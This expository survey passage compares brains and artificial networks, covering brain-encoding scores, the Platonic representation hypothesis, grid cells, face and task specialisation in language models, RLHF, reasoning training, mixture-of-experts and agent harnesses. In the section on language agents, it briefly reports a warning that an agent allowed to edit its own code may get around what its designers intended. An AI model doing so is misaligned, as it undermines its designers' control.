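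Researchers can check what a good fit proves by using data whose origin is known. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which picture in a set was the odd one out. They generated artificial judgements from each fitted model and tested whether the usual comparison could identify the model that had produced them. Sometimes a different model fitted best. Their data were judgements rather than brain signals, but encoding models use the same kind of flexible linear fit.

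Researchers also dispute the evidence that brains and language models share the goal of prediction. *Brain-AI convergence*, published in June 2026, argues that the two arrived independently at predicting the next word. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth propose in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that language models fit brain data because next-word prediction happens to produce features useful for many purposes. They point out that a model's best layers for predicting the next word are worse at predicting brain activity than earlier layers.

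*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. This strengthens the evidence for the correlation, but the paper also supports sceptics who doubt that word prediction is the main reason for it. If it were, the brain scores should have risen and fallen across the layers in a similar pattern to surprisal, the measure of how unexpected each word is, but the patterns differed. The paper suggests that the scores may mostly reflect stable word meanings.

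A single score for the whole brain can also hide a more specific resemblance. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prompting or further training to make six variants of a language model, each specialised in one domain, such as numbers, space or other people. They tested, for instance, whether the "social" variant was the best of the six at predicting activity in brain regions that earlier studies had linked to thinking about people.

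On average, the matching variant ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and recordings, and the effect was statistically significant in 12. Variants trained on pirate English or told to be experts on vintage typewriters did not produce comparable results. Overall brain scores hardly changed. These results suggest that models trained on text already contain representations suited to several brain systems, but they don't show that those representations are in separate parts of the model.

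Ellie Pavlick co-wrote two of the 2019 studies of BERT's grammar and shortcuts. In an interview for *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (Rajpal, 2026), Pavlick called it "extremely unlikely" that AI does exactly what humans do, but also thought it unlikely that there was no resemblance. Pavlick expects researchers to find some similar tools and some completely different mechanisms.

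### What happens as networks grow

If scale yields brain-like organisation, brain scores should keep rising as models get larger. In 2023 Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Huth found that the scores did keep rising, but slowly. They compared models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters against many hours of fMRI recordings from three people. Making a model 240 times larger raised its correlation with brain activity by about 15%.

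Larger models also produce more numbers for each word, which gives the regression more features to use in predicting brain activity. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues controlled for this in a 2025 study of language models of eight sizes at 34 points in training. When the number of features was equal, size no longer reliably predicted the brain score. The match with the brain's language network developed along with the models' knowledge of grammar. It was less closely related to their factual knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving for longer. Once models predicted words better than people do, further improvement was no longer associated with a better match. *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, by the science journalist Mordechai Rorvig, describes how much these correlations changed during training.

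The levelling off may occur because people reason largely outside the brain's language network. A model that learns physics would therefore not be expected to become more like that network, though it might become more like other regions. Still, scores on tests of ability and scores for similarity to the language network stop rising together after a certain point, so neither can be used as a measure of the other.

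A model may not need much text to predict brain responses well. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported in 2024 that a GPT-2 trained on 100 million words, a childhood's worth of text, predicted them nearly as well as one trained on far more. But their study used shuffled data, so the exact comparison is uncertain.

Vision networks may even have become less similar to the brain. During the 2010s, networks that recognised objects more accurately were better at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that this trend had reversed, with networks becoming worse at predicting the responses of neurons in monkeys as they became more accurate on ImageNet. The most accurate networks relied on different parts of a picture from those that drove the neurons.

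Linsley and colleagues restored much of the match by also training networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people find informative. They did this without giving the networks a new layout copied from the visual cortex. The result counts against the idea that scale alone makes networks brain-like, but it gives little support to the view that people must design the structure.

### The Platonic hypothesis

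In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of MIT proposed that all capable networks, even those trained on different data for different purposes, are approaching the same representation because their data come from the same world. They called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis," after Plato's idea of a reality behind the appearances.

Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised learner that tracks which things occur together. For two things a and b, it learns to make their representations similar in proportion to

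log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of meeting each thing, and P(a, b) is the probability of meeting both together. Suppose that dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5%, and both in 4%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes, so the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 8, and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. A learner that sees photographs and another that reads descriptions of the same scenes would find the same ratio, so both would place "dog" and "lead" equally close together.

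Huh and colleagues expect scale to strengthen the effect for three reasons. A network that has to do more tasks has fewer representations that work for all of them. A larger network is more likely to be able to contain the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They found that language models with better scores were also more similar to vision networks, even though neither had trained on the other's kind of data. They measured similarity by counting how many of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. The highest similarity score was about 0.16 out of 1, so around one neighbour in six matched. The researchers said they did not know whether this was a strong match with some noise or a weak match.

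They also listed limits of their own. An image contains information that no caption conveys, and a network built for one narrow task may have no use for a general picture of the world. Researchers also tend to copy each other's designs and use the same hardware, which could make networks similar for reasons unrelated to reality.

Brains learn from the same world, so the hypothesis would also predict that capable networks become like brains. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, tested this with 594 vision models and 36 language models. They used fMRI recordings of four people who looked at thousands of photographs. The vision models received the photographs and the language models received written captions. Instead of fitting a regression, they computed

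CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

K is a table of how similar the model's activity is for every pair of pictures, and L is the same table for the brain. HSIC measures how closely the values in the two tables vary together, so the result works much like a correlation. It is high when pictures that produce similar activity in the model also produce similar activity in the brain.

Higher test scores went with greater similarity to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. In a family of language models saved during training, similarity to the brain was nearly stable after 10% of the training text, when scores on two language tests were at about half their maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability.

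The order of events doesn't establish this. A network could learn early on that dogs resemble wolves, which would make it more like the brain, and later learn other things that raise its test scores. The people in the scanner read no captions, so the language results concern the contents of pictures rather than language processing. The high correlation for language models is based on only 36 models, many from the same few families.

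Other results in the study fit the convergence hypothesis less well. When Shen and colleagues grouped models by which brain regions they matched, the groups mainly followed the models' architecture, which should matter less and less if all good networks were approaching one representation. In language models, the middle layers' similarity to the brain also fell somewhat after an early rise. The positive trend in vision does not necessarily contradict Linsley and colleagues, who compared networks with individual neurons in monkeys. Shen and colleagues compared broad patterns across the human cortex, and a network could improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

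Stricter tests have found larger differences between networks and brains. Harel (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, objects that an accurate encoding model may have learned details of the pictures or sounds in its training data. In a video-game setting, such models poorly predicted brain responses to situations unlike those used to fit them. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) tests whether a model that matches one visual area of the brain also resembles the other visual areas as much as that area does. This pattern of resemblance is very stable from person to person, so a model that truly matches the area should share it. Even top-ranked vision models often did not, and models with practically equal scores on the usual measure differed sharply on this one.

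### The dispute over brain foundation models

By 2026 researchers were also training large networks on brain recordings. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes TRIBE v2, which Meta trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. It predicts brain activity from video, sound and text several times as accurately as traditional linear encoding models, including for people and tasks not in its training data.

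Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help them understand the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars because they expect more brain data to keep improving the models, as more text improved language models. On 11 November the *Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

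An earlier essay, The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, illustrates the difficulty with Newton's laws, which are short enough that someone could use them to explain to a child why pulling in their arms and legs makes them spin faster on a chair. A network with a huge number of parameters may predict the brain very well without anyone being able to reduce it to a comparable rule. This matters less to engineers, who could in principle copy a mechanism they don't understand. But predicting blood oxygen in each voxel doesn't provide a mechanism for thinking, so even a perfect TRIBE would not be a generally intelligent machine.

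Toneva's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) proposes using language models as biologists use fruit flies. Researchers can make a model's representations more like a person's by training it further on brain recordings, which Toneva calls brain-tuning. They can also change one part of the model and observe the effect, which they can rarely do with a human brain.

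## Specialised parts inside trained networks, 2018 to 2026

A network can predict brain activity well without dividing its work as a brain does. To find specialised parts, researchers look for units that respond during one kind of task, then change or remove them and see what the network can no longer do. They first studied networks that navigate or recognise pictures, and later studied language models.

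### Grid cells in navigation networks

In 2005 neuroscientists in Norway reported that some cells near a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is at any of many places in a room, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. These grid cells fall into a handful of groups, each with its own lattice spacing. Cells in the same group have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that animals use grid cells for path integration, and explains why the cells' arrangement suits that job. As a simplified example, suppose a corridor has 12 places. Three cells take turns firing along it, one at each place, and four others separately do the same. The first place activates the first cell in each group, and the fifth activates the second of the three and the first of the four. These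 seven cells give each of the 12 places a different combination, whereas using one cell per place would require 12 cells. Wherever the animal is, a step forward moves each group on to its next cell.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, looked for the same solution in a trained network. They gave a recurrent network the speed and turning of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and trained it to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire around one spot, and of cells that signal which way the head points. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units developed grid-like patterns. The spacings of these patterns clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres. The ratio between neighbouring spacings was about 1.5, which is within the range found in rodents.

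Banino and colleagues then built the network into a program that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. The program reached the goals more often than an expert human player and took shortcuts as soon as they opened. But the grid-like units, which appeared in all 100 repetitions with regularisation, such as randomly silencing half the layer's units at every step of training, did not appear without it.

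Later work showed that other choices mattered even more. For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had grid cells, even though the search favoured settings that had produced them before and a single unit with a high enough score counted as a success.

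Whether grids formed depended on what the network had to output. Networks that gave their position as coordinates didn't form grids, and neither did those that predicted place cells with a simple bump of activity around one spot. Grids appeared reliably only when each simulated place cell's bump was also surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity with a particular mathematical shape. Real place cells have no such ring. The programmer chose the width of the bump, which set the spacing of the grid. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells bumps of varied size and number, as in real animals, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

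Ben Sorscher and colleagues defended the idea that training produces grid cells, but they had also argued that the patterns Banino and colleagues found were no more regular than smoothed noise. The dispute continued through a rebuttal, a reply and two further rebuttals. In one of these, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

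Dorrell and Whittington think the two sides agree more than the dispute suggests. In their view, networks form grid cells robustly if they have to track position, represent it efficiently and keep their activity low and never negative. Researchers still don't know exactly which constraints are necessary. Schaeffer and colleagues later obtained several groups of grid cells in one network by choosing such constraints. Grid cells are therefore not just an accident of one program, but learning to navigate isn't enough to produce them.

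The mechanism also seems to differ between animals and trained networks, although their representations are similar. In animals, grid cells work with partner cells that respond to both place and direction of movement, and the measured connections between the two kinds fit a circuit that shifts activity from one grid cell to the next. In standard trained networks, units that fire in stripes across the arena do most of the position tracking, which the network can do without its grid cells.

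### Faces and objects

The brain's fusiform face area contributes much more to recognising faces than to recognising other things. In 2022, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues tested whether a similar division forms in convolutional networks (*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*). Networks trained only to name objects or only to tell faces apart did poorly on the other task. A network trained on both tasks did well at both, and developed one set of units that mattered mainly for faces and another mainly for objects.

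The early layers served both tasks and the later layers separated them, roughly as the brain does. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, told MIT News in *An optimized solution for face recognition*. She concluded that the brain has a separate system for faces because that is what an optimised solution looks like.

Finding a unit that responds strongly to faces is not enough to support this conclusion. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reported such units in a version of AlexNet with randomly shuffled connection strengths. Dobs and colleagues had better evidence because they also disabled units and measured which task the network then did worse on.

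The result weakens the argument that a face area in the brain must come from an inherited face processor, since training on faces and objects can produce separate units for each. It doesn't show that the human face area forms this way, or explain why it forms in nearly the same place in everyone. The researchers also chose the two tasks and supplied the labels, so the network learned to use separate units, but it didn't learn on its own to treat faces and objects as separate problems.

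In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) used similar networks to study why people see faces in things like clouds and electrical sockets. Networks that had learned to categorise objects matched human brain responses to pictures of such things better than networks that had not. Some peculiarities of human face perception may therefore arise because people have to recognise objects as well as faces.

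### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Language models are a harder test, because nobody divides their training into tasks. In August 2026 Han and colleagues looked inside six of them for the division that neuroscientists find in the brain between language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters.

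The researchers assembled 46 tasks. Eight tested language, such as matching a verb to its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning: nine on arithmetic, four on logic, and seven on computer code and simple algorithms. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical inputs with different right answers. In one pair, "132 − 129 =" becomes "130 − 129 =", so the answer changes from 3 to 1.

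The pairs make it possible to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer:

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × g

Here z is the neuron's activity on each version of the input, and g is the gradient, which measures how much the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers would change if the neuron's activity rose slightly. Suppose the original input is "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", and the alternative is "The key on the table", which should continue with "is". The gap is then the score for "are" minus the score for "is".

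If a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and g is 0.4, its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4, or 0.6. Replacing its activity for "keys" with its activity for "key" would reduce the model's preference for "are" by about 0.6. Another neuron might distinguish the two nouns more sharply, with activities of 3.0 and 0.2, but have a g of only 0.01. Its attribution would be 0.028, because the difference in its activity has little effect on the model's choice of verb. A neuron with the same activity for both nouns has an attribution of zero. The formula is approximate because it assumes that g stays constant as the activity changes.

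Han and colleagues added up each neuron's attributions over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. For every two tasks, they divided the number of neurons kept for both by the number kept for at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

If each task has a list of 2,000 neurons, two tasks with an overlap of 12.9% share about 457 neurons, and two with an overlap of 3.0% share about 117. Two random lists of that size from a model with two million neurons would share about two. Tasks from different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, even though they use mostly different ones.

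A program that sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps largely recovered the four domains. The groups' agreement with the domains was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The researchers then tested the neurons directly by ablation. For example, they might take the neurons most important for matching verbs to subjects and run the model on "132 − 129 =" with those neurons set to their activity on "130 − 129 =". If the model needed them for arithmetic, it should be more likely to answer 1. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

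| Domain of the chosen neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

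Language is the domain most separate from the others. In one demonstration, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car for days would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled its language neurons, the model got the physics right but wrote ungrammatical sentences. Disabling its physical-reasoning neurons instead left the grammar intact but made the physics wrong. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant.

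The size of the losses depends on the method. Giving a neuron its activity from the alternative input does more harm than removing its contribution, because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the highest-ranked neurons in one model to their average activity, accuracy within a domain fell by only about 2 to 8 points. The domains still differed, but the model could evidently do many of the tasks without those neurons.

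The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. The overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. A small number of neurons are highly specialised, while many others contribute a little to several kinds of task.

### The GPT-2 control

The tasks might group together because of their words. Problems about feelings mention people and problems about buoyancy mention water, so a model could use different neurons for them without reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the problems.

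GPT-2 got both versions of a language pair right 77% of the time. On the reasoning domains it did so only 3% to 9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its neurons showed the split between language and everything else, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning.

This is weaker evidence against the worry than it may seem. The attribution formula detects neurons that respond to the difference between two inputs and change the answer. If a model mostly ignores the difference, the formula can detect little, whether or not word meanings affect the grouping in better models. Han and colleagues made a more convincing, direct check by grouping the tasks by similarity of wording. They used four measures, and the highest agreement with the domains was only 0.39. The domains also helped to predict the neuron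 overlaps after the researchers controlled for similar wording, although the effect was much smaller with one measure than with the others.

The comparison with GPT-2 leaves unclear whether the difference comes from size or ability. Among the six large models, the separation between domains didn't grow steadily with size. The overlap within domains was 3.5 times the overlap between them in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 times in the 32-billion-parameter model and 4.3 times in the 123-billion-parameter model. A series of models of different sizes trained on the same text, like the one OpenAI made for GPT-3, would test the claim about scale much better.

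### Interference or inheritance

Neuroscientists have suggested that brains specialise partly to save energy, since using few neurons for each task takes less of it. This can't explain specialisation in a language model, because its training doesn't penalise many active neurons.

Han and colleagues propose instead that specialisation prevents interference. Near the end of a detective novel, predicting the next word may require working out who is lying, whether a bullet could have come through the window, and which suspects the clues rule out. If the same neurons represented all of this, the signals could get mixed up. Training could also cause interference, because adjusting shared neurons to improve the model's arithmetic could damage what it has learned about people. Separate neurons would avoid both problems. The explanation is plausible, but the study measured only the specialisation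 present after training and didn't test whether interference caused it.

Han and colleagues also compare brains and language models to bats and whales, which evolved echolocation separately. When unrelated species evolve the same trait, biologists take it as a sign that the trait solves a shared problem well. Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may likewise be a general principle of intelligent systems.

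The comparison has a serious weakness because language models are not independent of human brains. They learned from text written by people, who already had separate systems for language, formal reasoning and thinking about other minds. That text may carry traces of the division, since explaining an equation takes different knowledge from describing a quarrel, and the two tend to appear in different kinds of books. The easiest way for a model to imitate such text may be to form separate systems itself. In that case, the model inherited the division from people, and its similarity to the brain is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

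Besides inheritance, the specialisation could arise because the tasks call for different computations, no matter who wrote the text. Carrying a digit in a sum, for example, doesn't help anyone guess who is embarrassed. Networks trained without human text also specialise, as the face and object network did. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues reported in 2019 that small recurrent networks trained on many simple tasks formed groups of neurons that served particular tasks. But in both studies the researchers had already divided the training into tasks, and neither tested the four domains that Han and colleagues found.

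A better test would be to train a system without human text, for example on video and its own actions, and see whether physical and social reasoning still separate. This couldn't answer the question for language, because nobody can learn language without data from people.

The explanation hardly matters to an engineer who wants a machine with specialised parts, since training produced them either way, but it matters a great deal for the claim that any intelligent system would need them.

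### How far the match with the brain goes

The four domains come from brain research, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. They assigned those tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know in general about each brain network. For example, they counted deciding whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack as physical reasoning. The models' grouping therefore matches the one the researchers expected to find in brains. A scanner study using the same tasks could test that expectation.

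Some tasks within a domain are also very similar to each other. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and several arithmetic tasks appear once in digits and once in words. Near-duplicates should share neurons in any model that solves them, which raises the average overlap within domains. Near-duplicates can't explain the whole result, because less similar tasks, such as arithmetic and computer code, also shared more neurons with each other than with tasks from other domains.

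The models resemble the brain in their division of labour, which a system can share without having the same wiring. The brain's networks occupy separate patches of tissue with long-range connections between them. In the language models, the specialised neurons for all four domains were mixed together in the middle and later layers, and only the language neurons were also common in the early ones. Han and colleagues examined only the ordinary neurons in each layer, not the attention mechanism, which moves information between words. How the groups communicate remains to be studied, so the study offers little help in deciding whether to copy the brain's connections, as Yamakawa proposes.

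### Other searches for specialised parts

In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to locate the language network in a person's brain. They gave 18 language models sentences and strings of meaningless words, and picked out the units that responded more to the sentences. Disabling these units badly damaged the models' language, while disabling random units did not. The researchers used similar comparisons to look for units specialised in reasoning or in thinking about other people, and found them in some models but not others.

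The methods may explain part of the difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units that were more active during one kind of input, but a unit can be active without affecting the answer, as the face-selective units in untrained networks show. The attribution formula includes the effect on the answer.

Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle (2026) traced circuits, the smallest sets of components and connections that can perform a task. They compared tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. Circuits for the two kinds of task overlapped little, but so did circuits for different form tasks, which the human brain handles in one network. There was still some separation between the two kinds, because a circuit for one form task tended to work better on other form tasks than on reasoning or recall. These results make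 it less certain that language models have a single language system, although Han and colleagues found language to be the most distinct domain.

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) removed parts of Llama and Vicuna models to find out which modules, or blocks of parameters, mattered for which sets of test questions, and linked each set to the skills it required. Some modules clearly went together because they supported similar mixtures of skills, but the groups of skills that emerged showed no match with human cognitive categories such as memory, language and social cognition.

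They also tried using the groups in training. Fine-tuning only the modules associated with a skill changed those modules the most, but it gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning the same number of random modules. Fine-tuning all the modules worked best. If different kinds of knowledge were stored in different modules, fine-tuning the associated modules should have worked better than fine-tuning random ones.

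This result is compatible with the one from Han and colleagues. If neurons for grammar, arithmetic and social reasoning lie side by side in the same layers, a large block will contain some of each, so a search among blocks could miss a division among neurons. That division would still be less useful to engineers than one between blocks, because they couldn't improve or replace one faculty by working on one block.

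In July 2026, Sun, Lu and colleagues mapped models at an intermediate level in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. They then clustered features that responded to similar tasks and settled on 270 clusters, which they call parcels. One parcel responds when one statement contradicts another. Suppressing a parcel tended to change the output in the way the parcel's description predicted, and parcels in one model partly corresponded to parcels in two others.

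The parcels show that models contain recurring functional parts, but they are weaker evidence for a human-like arrangement. Sun and colleagues supplied both the list of abilities and the four levels they sorted them into (perception, representation, abstraction and application). They also chose the number of parcels, 270, using a score that combined several measures of quality, so it is not a count of natural divisions. The parcels improved predictions of brain activity in people following natural language, especially in regions involved in complex thought, but the researchers say that their framework doesn't imply "biological equivalence".

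### Whether single neurons have one job

These studies used different units partly because researchers disagree about what a single neuron does. The standard view has been that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts. If the standard view is right, two tasks may use the same neuron for different purposes, and neuron overlap may exaggerate how much the tasks have in common.

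In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately, so a neuron could have a different job for each. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim, because a neuron might still contribute different concepts in different texts.

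If these findings hold for other models, counting shared neurons is a more reliable way to compare tasks than many researchers assumed. The findings don't show that the neurons form groups like those in the brain. A neuron that detects only the word "not" would be completely specialised, but a model could use it in problems about logic, social situations and physics.

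## What was added to language models after GPT-3, 2022 to 2026

GPT-3 could only continue text. It had no memory beyond its 2,048-token context window, and it couldn't look anything up or run a program. Developers have since made models larger, but they have also added new stages of training and a lot of hand-written software. How much of the progress came from scale depends partly on what these additions do and whether people built them or a network learned them.

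### Training after pretraining

A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, because exam papers do. In early 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fixed this with instruction tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt. From these rankings a second network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a score, r. Its training reduces

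−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and r₁ is the score of the answer that people preferred. If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model is predicting that people will choose the first answer about 73% of the time. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers with higher scores.

People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Tuning the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. The small model can hardly have known more than GPT-3, so most of the gain must have come from making better use of what it knew. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

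Written reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a model with 540 billion parameters solved 57% of a set of school mathematics problems when the examples in its prompt included the working as well as the answers, compared with 18% when they included only the answers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before answering. Writing down an intermediate result adds it to the input for the next token. GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, but a model that writes the 1 down can use it in later steps. People supplied the format, but the ability to use it came from pretraining, and Wei and colleagues found the benefit only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

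Developers then trained models to reason in writing. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the frontier had barely risen above GPT-4 until OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in January 2025, in its paper on DeepSeek-R1. It gave a pretrained model problems with known answers and had it make a group of attempts at each one. A program checked the final answers and gave each attempt a reward, R. Each attempt then got an advantage,

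A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If one of four attempts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempt more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

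An experimental version, R1-Zero, was trained without examples of good reasoning. During training, its success rate on an American school mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and go back to try other methods. The final R1 was first trained on a few thousand worked examples, mainly to make its reasoning readable. DeepSeek also tried a programmed tree search like AlphaGo's but couldn't get it to work well at scale, so in this case the learned procedure worked better than the designed one.

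Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that pretrained models given hundreds of attempts at each problem solved at least as many problems as the same models after reinforcement learning. That would mean the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. A group at Nvidia replied that much longer training produced solutions the original model never found. Developers now run this stage for a long time. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 improved over many thousands of steps, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. Reinforcement learning therefore has something like a scaling law too, and it is hard to say whether its gains should be credited to scale or to new design.

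### Mixture-of-experts layers

The largest change inside the transformer itself is the mixture-of-experts layer. It replaces one big block of neurons with several smaller ones, the experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. If the router gives 0.6 to one expert, 0.4 to another and zero to the remaining six, those six do no work on that token. Using figures collected by the software company Druva, Mistral's 8x7B model of December 2023 had 46.7 billion parameters and used 12.9 billion of them per token, or 27.6%. The Chinese model Kimi K3, from 2026, has 2.8 trillion and uses about 50 billion, or 1.8%. The total grew sixtyfold while the part that runs on each token only quadrupled.

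Mixture-of-experts layers are used to save computation. People decide only how many experts there are and how many to use at once. The experts' jobs are learned and don't correspond to faculties of the mind, although the design resembles the modular one that supporters of built-in structure want. When Mistral's researchers looked at which experts their model used, they found nearly the same pattern for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific preprints, and a slightly different one for artificial mathematics exercises. The router's choices followed surface features, such as the indentation in computer code, more closely than subject matter.

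### Agents and the older architectures

Most of the hand-built additions are outside the network. A program called a harness gives the model a list of tools it can use, such as a search engine or a way to run code. When the model writes a request to use one, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The harness can also save notes to a file and load them later, which gives the system a memory that lasts from one task to the next.

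Sumers, Yao and colleagues noticed in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) that such programs resemble Soar. Soar's rules descend from production systems, which rewrite strings of symbols. For example, a rule might turn XYZ into XWZ. A language model also rewrites strings, turning a prompt X into X followed by Y, but it assigns a probability to every possible Y. It is a production system whose rules come from training, and nobody can read them. Cognitive architectures were invented to control production systems, so Sumers and colleagues proposed controlling language models in the same way.

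| Part | In Soar | In a language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Current situation and goals, as symbols | Variables the harness keeps between calls, some of which go into the prompt |
| Memory for events | Record of past situations | Logs of earlier attempts |
| Memory for facts | Stored facts | Documents, databases and the agent's own notes |
| Memory for skills | If-then rules | The model's parameters and the harness's code |
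| Choosing what to do | Rules propose and compare operators, and a fixed procedure picks one | The model proposes actions, and the model or the code picks one |
| Learning | New rules, new facts, rewards | Saving notes or programs, or training the model further |

An agent called Reflexion, for example, stores a conclusion from a failed attempt, such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", and reads it before the next attempt. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves programs that worked and reuses them in later tasks. This is close to Soar's chunking, although Voyager relies only on its tests to show that a saved program is sound. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent change its own code is much riskier than letting it add facts, because the agent can introduce bugs or get around what its designers intended.

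A harness like this is a cognitive architecture by the definition used for Soar and ACT-R, since its designers specify it in terms of remembering, deciding and learning. But it is a thin one, because the model's parameters contain the kind of knowledge that TacAir-Soar's developers had to write as 8,000 rules, as well as most of the skill in proposing actions. Sumers and colleagues fitted their scheme to existing agents, some of which have no long-term memory, so the good fit doesn't show that an agent needs all of these parts, and measuring what a part contributes requires testing the agent without it.

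### What a harness adds

The clearest measurements use ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell of the result right.

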